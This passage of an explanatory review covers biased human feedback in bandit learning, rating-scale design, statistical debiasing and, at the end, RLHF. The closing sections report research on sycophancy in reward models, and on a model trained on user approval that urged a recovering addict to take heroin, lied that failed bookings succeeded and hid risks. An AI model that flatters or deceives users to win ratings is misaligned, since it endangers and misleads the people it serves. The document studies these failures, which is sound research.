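The proof requires inflation to disappear as the payment does. If even the smallest gift added 0.1 to a report, the thousandth paid report would be as inflated as the first and the proof would fail. This seems quite possible, because a customer who gets a free coffee may feel obliged to rate kindly whatever the coffee cost. Liu and colleagues cite research linking discounts and coupons to higher evaluations, but none on how the effect changes with the size of the payment. A shop could test this by giving random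 customers coupons of different values, including some worth almost nothing. A discount would probably also make some people actually happier with their purchase. That part of the increase isn't report bias, but it would still mislead the shop about later customers who don't get the discount.

Two later papers extend the model and keep the same assumption about inflation. *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) lets the products' true values change over time, as a snow boot's does between winter and summer. Regret then grows roughly with √T if the values change suddenly a fixed number of times, and with T^(2/3) if they change gradually by no more than a fixed total. Bandit algorithms already had these rates without payments, so the slower learning comes from the changing values, not the inflation. Payments grow no faster than regret, and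 much more slowly with some of the algorithms.

Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits*, allow infinitely many products, provided that similar products have similar values. Their algorithm divides the range of products into small regions and tests one product from each. Over T rounds, regret and payments grow no faster than T^((d+1)/(d+2)), apart from logarithmic factors, where d is roughly the number of traits needed to describe a product. If the value also depends on the customer, d includes the customer's traits. Leaving out constants as well, the bound for a million rounds is 10,000 with one trait and about 316,000 with ten. The second figure would mean an average loss of almost a third of a point per round, so the guarantee is weak for products with that many traits.

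### Favouring familiar kinds of candidates

Payment-induced inflation fades because the shop needs to pay less and less. In the hiring model by Faw and colleagues, the bias never has to fade, because everyone hired joins the committee that assesses the next candidates:

average report on a group = group's true value × f(group's share of the committee)

The committee consists of some founding members and everyone hired since, and f never falls as a group's share of the committee rises. Suppose f equals that share, and two groups are worth 0.4 and 0.6. If the founding committee has 20 members from the worse group and 10 from the better one, the reports average 0.27 for the worse group and 0.20 for the better. Hiring from the group that looks better then raises its share and lowers the other's, which makes the mistake harder to notice. In the paper's simulations, standard algorithms sometimes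 chose the worse group more often even when the founding committee favoured the better one.

Giving every remaining group an equal number of turns restores the right order, as the previous section described, but with ten groups it shrinks the gaps in reports to a tenth of their true size. The number of reports needed grows with the square of that factor, so regret is about 100 times as high as with honest reports. For K groups in general:

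cost factor in regret ≈ 1 / f(1/K)²

Faw and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better, even if it knows f and the founding committee exactly. Dividing each report by its factor would multiply the noise, as correcting for herding does. Hiring mostly from one group would make the reports on that group clearer but those on the others fainter. At most half of the groups can have a share larger than 2/K at any time.

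The number of rounds also must be set in advance. When it is unknown, the usual solution is to restart a bandit algorithm for longer and longer runs, but here a restart doesn't remove the people already hired. The model also lets the committee grow forever, unlike real committees.

A similar model could describe users who overrate the kinds of videos they have often seen. But experiments on mere exposure suggest that familiarity can make people like things more, not just rate them more highly. If so, a platform that treated the whole increase in ratings as bias would ignore a real benefit.

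### Distorted rating scales

A widely used model of ratings adds an unknown constant to each item's true reward. A worse item with a large enough constant then stays ahead for good. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, replace this with a distortion that applies to all items in the same way:

rating = h(true reward, random noise)

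They assume that the average rating always rises with the true reward, so the best item also has the highest average rating. They study algorithms that learn from stored ratings and can't collect more. The aim is to find the best policy, a rule for which item to choose in each situation.

An algorithm can find the best policy if the stored data cover every item in every situation well. If the data reliably cover only the best policy's choices, the algorithm must avoid favoring an item just because two or three lucky ratings gave it a high average. The standard precaution is to subtract a penalty from each item's average, with a larger penalty for items with fewer ratings. This works with ordinary noise, but Ji and colleagues prove that it can fail permanently when extreme ratings are more common and the algorithm is given only the variance of the noise. It works again if the algorithm is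 given the full distribution of the noise, which they consider unrealistic.

Distortion also affects how fast an algorithm learns. In the paper's main example, the average rating is the square of the reward. Items with rewards of 0 and 0.1 then have average ratings of 0 and 0.01, so with the same noise, telling them apart takes 100 times as many ratings as it would without distortion. With n ratings, the loss can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) without distortion. At the slower rate, halving the loss takes 16 times as many ratings instead of four.

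The same distortion makes good items easier to tell apart, since rewards of 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.64 and 0.81. Inflated marketplace ratings have the opposite effect. If the average rating were 1 − (1 − reward)², items worth 0.9 and 1 would average 0.99 and 1. The ranking would stay the same, but the best items would be the hardest to tell apart. One of the paper's technical conditions excludes scales like this one, which flatten out completely at the top, so its guarantees don't cover a case that is very important for recommenders.

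Ji and colleagues also compare ratings with pairwise preferences, where people see two items and say which is better. They use the standard Bradley–Terry–Luce model:

chance of choosing A over B = e^(reward of A) / (e^(reward of A) + e^(reward of B))

If people choose according to their true rewards, an existing algorithm learns the best policy with a loss that shrinks with n^(−1/2), even when the data don't cover everything. Preferences then seem clearly better than ratings, but only because the model distorts the ratings and not the choices. When Ji and colleagues apply the same distortion to both, the advantage disappears. For two items on a scale from 0 to 1, with ordinary noise in the ratings:

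ratings needed / comparisons needed < (variance of the noise in ratings) / 4

If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, ratings need less than a sixteenth as many answers as comparisons. This exaggerates the case for ratings, because the choice formula makes choices very noisy on such a short scale. Even an item worth 1 beats an item worth 0 only 73% of the time.

Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of preferences, for example in training ChatGPT, that people's choices are probably less biased than their ratings. That may be true, but preferences could also work well because a harsh grader's harshness cancels out when he compares two films. The model uses the same h for everyone, so it doesn't capture this advantage of comparisons.

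### Evaluators who sometimes reverse the answer

Bandit algorithms can learn from comparisons as they go. In a dueling bandit, the algorithm shows two options in each round and learns only which one the user prefers. Tang, Zhou and Huang (2025), in *Tackling Biased Evaluators in Dueling Bandits*, assume that each evaluator reports the true result of a comparison with probability η and the opposite result otherwise. If A truly beats B with probability p, then:

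reported chance that A wins = 0.5 + (2η − 1) × (p − 0.5)

Suppose p is 0.8. Evaluators with η = 0.9 report A as the winner 74% of the time, while those with η = 0.6 do so 56% of the time. At η = 0.5, their answers carry no information. Below 0.5, the answers become useful again because an algorithm that knows η can reverse them. The algorithm solves the formula for p and weights each evaluator by (2η − 1)². Evaluators who are right either 90% or 10% of the time get a weight of 0.64, while those who are right 60% of the time get only 0.04. Total regret grows roughly with √T, and its bound is inversely proportional to the average weight.

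When η is unknown, the algorithm alternates between estimating the preferences and estimating the evaluators' reliability. The answers alone can't fully determine both, because they would look the same if every preference were reversed and every evaluator were wrong as often as they are now right. The method therefore needs a sensible starting guess, such as that most people are right more often than wrong. Tang and colleagues report up to 86.9% less regret than with other methods in their experiments.

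This kind of bias is closer to random noise, however, because an evaluator with η at 0.6 is equally unreliable about every pair and doesn't favour any option. As long as evaluators are right more often than wrong on average, the better option still wins most reported comparisons, and an ordinary algorithm would eventually find it. Someone who always picks the brand they know is a harder problem, because their errors all favour that brand.

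### When errors can take any form

*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) allows user errors of any pattern, including consistent favouritism. In each round, the user can misjudge the difference in value between two options. The total corruption, C, is the sum of the sizes of these errors over all T rounds. Cheng and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of max(√T, C), even if the algorithm knows C and the errors fade steadily.

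A case with two options shows why. Suppose B is worse than A by 0.1, and users overrate B by 0.1. The two now look identical, so the algorithm can only guess. While the errors last, each round adds 0.1 to C and about 0.05 to regret, so regret is proportional to C. Errors that shrink over time can have the same effect if the options are closer in value. If the error in round t is t^(ρ−1), for some ρ between 0 and 1, a gap of T^(ρ−1), the size of the last error, can stay hidden for all T rounds. Regret is then about T × T^(ρ−1) = T^ρ, which is also the order of C.

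Errors that fade fast enough do little harm. If the error in round t is 1/√t, the errors add up to about 2,000 over T = 1,000,000 rounds, which is of the same order as √T = 1,000. Cheng and colleagues also give an algorithm that nearly matches the lower bound when errors fade at a known rate.

If the bias stays at 0.1 per round, C reaches 100,000 after a million rounds. Both C and the lower bound on regret grow in proportion to T, so robustness alone gives no useful guarantee against a bias that never fades. The same limit applies to methods designed for unknown errors. One that Cheng and colleagues analyse has regret of the order T^(1−α) + T^α × C, where the platform chooses α between 0 and 1/4. No choice of α makes this sublinear when C is proportional to T. Lowering α from 0.25 to 0.1 lets the method tolerate more corruption, but with honest feedback it raises the bound for a million rounds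 from about 32,000 to 251,000, ignoring constants.

This also explains why the payment model works, since its total inflation grows only with log T, which is a very small amount of corruption. The hiring committee's bias doesn't fade, but the algorithm can handle it because similar shares produce similar biases.

*The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback* (Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud, 2022) gives another example of a permanent bias that an algorithm can correct. Evaluators always mark one group of options up and another down by the same unknown amount. The platform knows each option's group, and an option's true value depends only on its listed traits, in the same way for both groups.

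Suppose customers mark all chain restaurants down by 0.2 compared with family restaurants. Comparisons between two chains are still correct. To compare a chain with a family restaurant, the platform has to measure the markdown, for example from one restaurant of each type with otherwise the same traits. Both may be mediocre, so sending customers to them adds regret. An algorithm that recommends only restaurants that still look promising may never measure the markdown and can have linear regret.

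Using n rounds for the measurement can add about n to regret and leaves an error of about 1/√n. If that error leads the platform to choose the wrong group, it then loses up to about 1/√n in each of the T rounds. The two losses balance when n is T^(2/3), or 10,000 rounds out of a million, and total regret is of the same order. With honest reports, regret would be closer to √T, or 1,000. If one group contains all the nearly best options, most of the extra regret disappears because a rough estimate of the markdown is enough.

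### Users who are still learning their own taste

Users can also give misleading feedback because they don't yet know what they like. In *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2022) study a platform that offers two items in each round and sees only which one the user picks. The user picks based on a guess of how good each item will be, then updates the guess after trying the chosen one. These guesses are accurate only for items similar to ones the user has tried. The resulting choices can mislead the platform in the same way as report bias, though they aren't report bias because the user chooses before the experience. For example, someone who has only watched action films may turn down a documentary they would love, and so never learn that they would love it.

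The platform's algorithm keeps a set of the tastes that the user could plausibly have. It uses a choice to rule out part of the set only if the user has had enough relevant experience to make that choice reliable. Otherwise, it first offers unfamiliar kinds of items so that the user can learn about them. After a while, it stops exploring and recommends the items that best fit the remaining tastes.

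Regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(1/2+γ), where γ is higher for users who learn more slowly or choose more erratically. For a user who learns about as efficiently as a good statistical method, γ is close to zero and regret grows roughly with √T. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million rounds is 1,000 when γ is zero and about 32,000 when γ is 0.25. When γ is 0.5 or above, the user's errors may never fade, and the platform can't guarantee sublinear regret.

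The algorithm needs an upper limit on γ. It also relies on the model's assumption that the user picks one of the two items every time. A real person who sees two unfamiliar items may close the app instead, especially if the platform keeps offering such pairs.

### Which assumptions have experimental support

Experiments support some of the general ideas behind these models, but mostly not the specific rules that the proofs need.

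| Model | Has some experimental support | Lacks experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Discounts and coupons can raise evaluations | Inflation disappears as the payment approaches zero |
| Familiarity | Repeated exposure can raise ratings | The effect depends only on an option's share of past choices |
| Distorted scales | The same person's ratings vary at random | One rule links reward to average rating for all items |
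| Reversed comparisons | People choose fairly accurately among a few options | Each person is equally reliable about every pair |
| Fading errors | People refine their preferences through experience | Errors fade fast enough to keep C small |
| Learning users | People sometimes explore when they are uncertain | Accuracy improves with similar items at the required rate |

There is evidence against two of the assumptions in the last column. In the sitcom experiment, people's ratings of the same episode depended on the prediction they saw. A single rule for converting rewards to ratings can't produce that difference, so a site that displays different numbers beside different items can't rely on average ratings to rank those items correctly. On the online labour market, employers' ratings moved further from their satisfaction over nine years, so experience with a rating system doesn't necessarily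 make ratings more accurate.

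## Remedies tested: better questions and statistical correction

Filippas and colleagues studied an online labour market where employers gave more and more stars for similar work. In 2018 the site tried asking employers differently worded questions, and for three months their answers were much more varied and informative. A platform can also keep its question and correct the ratings statistically. This works well when the bias comes from who rates, but much less well when the ratings themselves are false.

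### Words instead of numbers

*Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2018) analysed the site's experiment. For 90 days, employers who had just finished a job saw an optional extra question in the private part of the feedback form. The site randomly assigned each employer one of six versions of the question and showed them the same version after every later job. A control group saw no extra question.

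| Question | Answers, worst to best | Average answer (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4.59 |
| Overall rating | Terrible, mediocre, good, great, phenomenal, best possible | 3.65 |
| Compared with others you have hired | Worst, below average, average, above average, well above average, best | 3.76 |
| The same, with a note that the answer won't affect the worker's score | The same | 3.78 |
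| The same, with the answers in random order | The same | 3.46 |
| Compared with your expectations | Much worse, worse, about the same, better, far better, beyond what I could have expected | 3.34 |

On the numeric scale, 80.6% of ratings were fives, while the top answer made up no more than 35.8% of ratings on any verbal scale. The first two rows use the same question, so the difference between them comes only from the answer options.

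Garg and Johari's explanation is that people don't like to feel dishonest. An employer can give five stars for mediocre work without feeling dishonest, because five stars has come to mean that, but calling the same worker the best they have ever hired would be an obvious lie. Still, employers didn't take the words literally, since they rated more than 80% of workers "above average" or better. The scale works because it has three positive answers, so an employer can be kind without using the top one.

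Telling employers that their answer wouldn't affect the worker made almost no difference. They may already have assumed that a new private question had no consequences, so this result doesn't necessarily count against the idea that employers inflate ratings out of kindness.

To test whether the answers were informative, Garg and Johari checked how often employers rehired a worker during the experiment, given their first rating of that worker. The rehire rate was 1.56 times the average after the top answer on the scale comparing workers with others, compared with 1.18 times after a five on the numeric scale.

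Much of that gap follows from how many workers get a five on the numeric scale. If about 80% do, the rehire rate among them can't exceed 1.24 times the average, even if employers never rehire anybody else. The actual rate was close to that limit, and employers almost never rehired a worker they had given less than a five. So the numeric scale already separated out the workers employers didn't want back. The verbal scale also distinguished among the other workers, with rehiring falling gradually from one answer to the next.

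Rehiring shows what one employer thought of a worker, which may not help the next employer. Garg and Johari also compared workers' ratings in each group with the average rating the same workers received from employers in the other groups. The verbal scale separated good workers from middling ones better than the numeric scale. This comparison is noisy, because many of the averages come from about three ratings. It also somewhat favours the scale comparing workers with others, since two of the other groups answered nearly the same question.

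### Whether the new scale stays honest

The verbal ratings didn't visibly rise over the 90 days. By contrast, when the site introduced a numeric scale in 2007, the average rating rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 in the first three months.

Employers became more generous as they gave more ratings on three of the five verbal versions. Each further rating was 0.008 to 0.014 points higher, which would add up to about a full point after 100 ratings. That would raise an average of 3.8 to 4.8, which is higher than the average on the numeric scale. Some of the rise may reflect better experiences, because employers can keep rehiring the workers they like. There was no clear rise on the version with adjectives.

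The bigger uncertainty is how employers would answer if the site used their answers in search results or showed them to anyone, since it did neither. When the site announced in 2015 that it would publish averages of another private score, employers immediately began inflating that score. Garg and Johari expect some inflation of the new ratings too. The site could measure it by displaying these ratings for a random half of workers and comparing how employers rate the two halves.

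Some platforms may not want a scale that singles out the best. Lyft, the ride-hailing company, describes four stars out of five as "OK, could have been better", which encourages passengers to give five unless something went wrong. That makes sense if the company mainly wants to find bad drivers, but it gives an algorithm little help in choosing between good ones.

### Asking different users different questions

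Everyone in the labour-market experiment kept the same question throughout. Shan, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Two is better than one*, show mathematically that a platform can rank items better by giving users different questions. They consider yes-or-no questions, such as "Did you have a good experience?" and the stricter "Was this the best experience you have ever had?" In their model, a rating scale is a function β that maps an item's quality to the chance of a positive answer. Quality means the item's rank in the catalogue, so an item with quality 0.7 is better than 70% of items.

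They measure success over all pairs of items:

ranking score = share of pairs in the right order − share of pairs in the wrong order

Ties count as zero, so a perfect ranking scores 1. Any scale can be split into a lenient one and a strict one, each for half of the users:

lenient scale = 2β, or 1 if that is smaller

strict scale = 2β − 1, or 0 if that is larger

Suppose an item has a 30% chance of a positive answer on the original scale. Two users give it 0.6 positive answers on average, with a variance of 0.42. After the split, one user answers on a lenient scale, where the chance is 60%, and the other on a strict scale, where it is zero. The average stays at 0.6, but the variance falls to 0.24. Shan and colleagues prove that splitting a scale never lowers the ranking score, and raises it unless the original question was already a perfect cut-off or got the same response for every item.

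With one question for each of k ratings, the best fixed set consists of evenly spaced cut-offs. For k = 4, the questions are whether the item is better than 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the catalogue. The number of positive answers then sorts items into five equal groups. The ranking is right for any two items in different groups, and two random items share a group with probability 1/5. The score is therefore 0.80, or in general:

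best score with fixed questions = 1 − 1/(k + 1)

The platform can do better if each question depends on the earlier answers. Take an item of quality 0.7. The first user says it is in the top half, so the platform asks the second whether it is in the top quarter, and gets a no. The next two cut-offs are 0.625 and 0.6875, and both users say yes. Four answers have placed the item between 0.6875 and 0.75, one of 16 equal groups:

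best score with adaptive questions = 1 − 1/2^k

| Design, with four ratings per item | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| One question for everyone | at most 0.73 |
| Four fixed questions | 0.80 |
| Two rounds of two questions | 0.89 |
| Each question depends on all earlier answers | 0.94 |

The platform has to use the order of the answers to benefit from adaptive questions. An item that gets yes, no, no, no is just above the middle of the catalogue, while one that gets no, yes, yes, yes is just below it. Counting positive answers would rank the second item higher, even though it is worse. Shan and colleagues prove that with counts alone, adaptive questions can't beat the 0.80 that fixed ones achieve.

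The formulas assume that people answer exactly as the question intends, but no customer can tell whether a plumber is better than 68.75% of plumbers. If each answer is wrong at random 10% of the time, the adaptive questions still score higher in the same model, at about 0.75 compared with 0.65 for the four fixed questions. The result about splitting a scale doesn't require exact answers, but the two new questions must produce the lenient and strict scales in the formulas.

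Shan and colleagues describe an earlier test of whether real wording can produce a desired scale. In that test, 200 online workers judged whether short English texts deserved a given adjective "or better", with adjectives ranging from "Abysmal" to "Phenomenal". A suitable mix of these questions came close to the target scale except for the worst texts, where no question separated texts that experts had ranked differently.

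Consistent bias is harder to correct. In the model, the chance of a positive answer depends only on the item's quality and the question. But if customers rate family businesses generously, they will probably do so whichever question they get. Adaptive questions could also cause herding, even on a site that hides past ratings, because someone asked whether a restaurant is in the top tenth can guess that earlier customers liked it.

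### Subtracting the bias

A platform that already has millions of ratings might prefer to correct them. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* compares correcting ratings for anchoring with changing how a site displays its predictions. The researchers corrected ratings they already knew to be biased, which should have made the job easier, but they found the correction "very problematic", most likely because anchoring varies so much between users and items.

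A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose two people think a film deserves three stars, and both see a prediction of 4.5. One ignores the number and the other moves 70% of the way towards it, so the average pull is 35%, the figure from the joke experiments. The platform corrects both ratings as Tang and Ho's first model suggests, subtracting 0.35 times the displayed number and dividing by 0.65:

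| | True opinion | Rating | Corrected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the number | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.19 |
| Follows it closely | 3.00 | 4.05 | 3.81 |

The corrected ratings average 3.0, so the film's overall score is right. But the correction made the first person's rating, which had been accurate, 0.8 stars too low, and it barely improved the second person's. A recommender that learns individual tastes from these ratings would be wrong about both people.

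Adomavicius and colleagues are more hopeful in their 2022 review, writing that some later corrections "show promise". Their example is a model of herding from *Modeling the Assimilation-Contrast Effects in Online Product Rating Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and Lui, 2017). The model adds the influence of earlier ratings to matrix factorisation and learns the form of that influence from 42 million Amazon and TripAdvisor ratings. In these data, the next rating tended to follow the earlier average, except when that average was far from the product's quality. The model predicted ratings with up to 12% lower squared error than ordinary matrix factorisation.

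The model's prediction error isn't good evidence that the correction recovers people's opinions, because it measures how well the model predicts the next posted rating, including any effect of herding. Koren's baseline for Netflix also predicted ratings well without identifying anyone's taste. Zhang and colleagues also had to use a product's average rating as its approximate true quality to show how ratings responded to earlier ones. If herding had pushed that average up, they would have been comparing ratings with a value that was too high.

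Earlier corrections relied on ratings people gave before seeing anyone else's, which ordinary sites don't have. Outside information makes correction much easier. *Debiasing Evaluations That Are Biased by Evaluations* considers students who rate a course more highly when they get a better grade. The university has the grades and can use them to correct the ratings, although good teaching can also lead to good grades.

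YouTube already uses a correction for familiarity, which Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation*. Users tend to give higher ratings to familiar content, so YouTube's system predicts higher ratings for it. The correction is a division:

corrected score = predicted rating / average predicted rating of equally familiar videos

Suppose the predictions average 4.5 for channels a user often watches and 3.6 for channels new to the user. Each video's score is its prediction divided by the average for its group. A video from a familiar channel with a prediction of 4.6 scores 1.02, and one from a new channel with a prediction of 3.9 scores 1.08, so the video from the new channel ranks higher.

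This correction treats the entire advantage of familiar videos as bias, although people also return to channels because they like them. Ren and colleagues report that users spent a larger share of their time on new content while total watch time and short-term satisfaction stayed stable. The correction therefore seems to have done little harm, and users may benefit from the variety, but these results don't show that the familiar videos' ratings were too high.

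### Giving rare ratings more weight

Statistical correction works better when the problem is selection bias. Inverse propensity weighting gives each rating a weight of 1 divided by its propensity, the chance that the platform would record it. If someone had a one-in-ten chance of rating a film, their rating counts ten times, once for them and nine times for similar people who did not rate it.

Suppose 100 people watch a film. Forty think it deserves five stars and 60 think it deserves two, so the true average is 3.2. Half of the people who loved it leave a rating, but only a tenth of the others do, which gives 20 fives and 6 twos. The plain average is 4.31. With weights of 2 and 10, the average is right:

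(20 × 2 × 5 + 6 × 10 × 2) / 100 = 3.2

The same thing happens on average when the numbers vary by chance. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) shows that a rating with probability p of appearing and a weight of 1/p contributes, on average, what it would if everybody rated.

Now suppose the disappointed viewers are too kind to give two stars and give three instead.

| | Plain average | Weighted average | True average |
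|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ratings | 4.31 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Disappointed viewers add a star | 4.54 | 3.80 | 3.20 |

Weighting recovers the average the film would have had if all 100 people had rated it, but that average is 0.6 too high because some people inflate their ratings out of kindness. Those people rarely leave ratings, so their kindness adds only 0.23 to the plain average. Weighting makes their ratings count for more, which raises the inflation from 0.23 to 0.6.

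In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied these weights to both testing and training recommenders. For one test, they built a complete table of film ratings and hid about 95% of it, with high ratings more likely to stay visible. They compared two flawed sets of predictions. One predicted five stars for many films whose true rating was one, while the other made the same number of mistakes on films whose true rating was four.

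| Predictions | True average error | Estimate from visible ratings | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake one-star films for five | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Mistake four-star films for five | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

Without weighting, the much worse predictions looked better, because hardly any of the one-star ratings were visible.

In that test, the researchers set the propensities themselves, but real platforms have to estimate them. Schnabel and colleagues tried two ways of doing so. For Yahoo's song ratings, they used a small sample of ratings of randomly chosen songs, as Marlin and colleagues had done. Weighting cut the average prediction error for random songs from 1.15 to 0.81 stars.

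They also had 290 online workers browse a shop of 300 coats, choose the one they most wanted, and rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. This time they estimated the propensities from traits such as the worker's age and the type of coat, without using any random ratings. The error fell only from 0.92 to 0.86. The datasets differ in many ways, but the gain may have been smaller because people's choices depended on tastes that those traits didn't capture.

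The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) stresses that weighting is guaranteed to remove selection bias only if the propensities are correct, and that finding correct propensities is an open problem. Very small propensities also make the result unstable, because a single rating with a propensity of 1% is counted 100 times. Schnabel and colleagues suggest that overestimating the smallest propensities can reduce this instability, though it introduces some bias.

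Weighting can't correct for missing answers when the propensity, or the probability of getting an answer, is zero. Kuaishou never asks people who immediately swipe away from a video whether they liked it, so it has no answers from them to weight.

Schnabel and colleagues note that the prediction a site displays can influence who rates an item. Weighting can account for that, but if the prediction also changes the ratings people give, weighting doesn't correct those ratings.

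### Choosing a remedy

A new question improves only future ratings, so Garg and Johari suggest that the labour market ask both the old and the new question until it no longer needs the old ratings.

A new question also doesn't bring in people who prefer not to answer. About 95% of employers in the control group submitted feedback, compared with 89% or 90% in the groups with an extra question. Some employers may have given up on the longer form, or the lower counts may leave out those who skipped the optional question. If the missing employers were mostly unhappy, the verbal scale has a selection problem that only weighting or follow-up could fix.

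Statistical correction requires knowing the form of the bias, and most methods in the 2020 survey address only one or two biases at a time. A platform can redesign its questions without knowing why people inflate their ratings, but the redesign works only if people keep using the new words as intended. The choice depends partly on what the platform can measure. If it knows whom it asked and who answered, it is well placed to correct for selection bias. If it suspects that users inflate ratings out of kindness but has no private answers to compare with public ones, it should start by changing the question.

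A small sample of ratings for randomly chosen items would help with either remedy. In Yahoo's song data, Schnabel and colleagues used about 2,700 ratings of random songs to correct more than 300,000 ordinary ratings for selection bias. To measure report bias too, a platform would have to collect such a sample privately, without first showing users a predicted or average rating. It would also have to collect new samples from time to time, because people's rating habits change.

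## AI models trained on human approval

Chatbots also learn from people's ratings, and biased ratings can do more damage in a chatbot than in a recommender. A recommender picks from existing items, such as films or restaurants, while the language model behind a chatbot writes its own answers. If people overrate flattering answers, training can make the model write more and more of them.

### From ratings to a reward model

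A language model first learns to predict text and to imitate good answers. Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they think is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those picks by scoring each answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

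The scores usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula that Ji and colleagues used for preferences. This formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a judge's harshness cancels out.

Developers also penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With ideal training, this gives:

new chance of an answer = original chance × e^(score / λ) / constant

The constant makes the chances add up to 1, and λ is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is weak, small differences in score have large effects.

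Chatbot users rarely compare two answers. They give one answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or, more often, don't rate it at all. A reward model can learn to predict these ratings too, but a user's harshness doesn't cancel out as it does when the same user compares two answers.

### A bias that raters share

Suppose 20% of comparisons come from raters who are exhausted or distressed, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the more comforting answer. When two answers are otherwise equally good, raters as a group will pick the comforting one 53% of the time instead of 50%. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would make the 53% estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

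Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use these numbers, which they call illustrative, to argue that raters' passing states can bias feedback even after averaging. Moods that push ratings in different directions cancel out, but a bias remains when the average mood shifts, perhaps because many raters spend long days reading about abuse or self-harm.

Raters who share an employer and a schedule may also make similar errors. This doesn't change the 3-point shift, but it makes the data less informative than they look. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

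A shift from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the comforting answer's score. If λ is 0.1, the answer's odds rise by a factor of e^1.2, or 3.3. A model that would have given comforting answers 10% of the time after training on unbiased ratings would then give them 27% of the time, or 55% if λ is 0.05.

So far this is a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that such strain changes how people compare chatbot answers. A company could test this by giving randomly chosen raters more distressing material and checking whether their later choices shift.

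### Agreement with users' mistakes

Most research on biased approval is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a language model can learn raters' preference for agreement even if the reward model has unlimited data and fits every comparison perfectly.

Whether training on ratings makes a model agree with users' mistakes more often depends on how strongly raters feel, as well as how often they favour agreement. Suppose raters compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections 60% of the time, but to the tenth, an exceptionally clear one, only 1% of the time. The corrections then get a slightly higher average score, because the reward model's scores are in log odds, and one 99% preference outweighs eleven 60%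 preferences. The result also depends on how often the original model agrees with mistakes. If it does so only 0.1% of the time, multiplying the odds by 3.3 raises that to just 0.33%.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers generated several answers to a prompt and kept the top-scoring one, increasing the number of answers made sycophancy more common on these prompts and less common on the others.

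These results show that reward models often favour agreement, but they don't show that raters do. A reward model may favour the user's answer to a trivia question simply because it can't identify the right one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on four sets of questions and measured how often a model that had been right switched to the user's suggestion. The rate varied from 12% to 87%. Suppressing an internal signal linked to agreement lowered the rate in 17 of the 20 tests, but raised it from 76% to 89% in one.

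In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was in three public datasets of people's choices between answers. The model's grades matched human judgments in about 92% of test cases.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
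| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of this preference for agreement is reasonable, since a good answer should agree with a user who is right. The datasets differ most when the user is wrong. For false moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer's win rate was 23.4 percentage points higher than its loss rate in Chatbot Arena, but slightly lower than its loss rate in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement.

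That seems right, but even a weak preference can have a large effect. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets, more than the 53% in the example above. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a model trained on a dataset full of correct claims could learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

The differences between datasets suggest that the choice of rater matters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because people who hold a mistaken belief will favour answers that match it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts. An experiment could test the conjecture by having prompt writers and independent raters compare the same answers.

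### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a developer trains a model directly on users' approval. They first released the work in 2024, before the best-known real case. They had other language models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and rate its answers. After each round, they trained the Llama model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones.

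In all four settings, the model learned harmful ways to get better ratings:

- When users wanted support for a harmful habit, it encouraged them. It told one simulated chef, who had promised to stay clean after an overdose, to take a little heroin before a food critic's visit.
- When a booking system failed, it told users that the booking had gone through, since they couldn't see the error.
- When users were unsure about doing something risky, it left out the dangers.
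- When users asked about politics, it agreed with them however extreme their views were.

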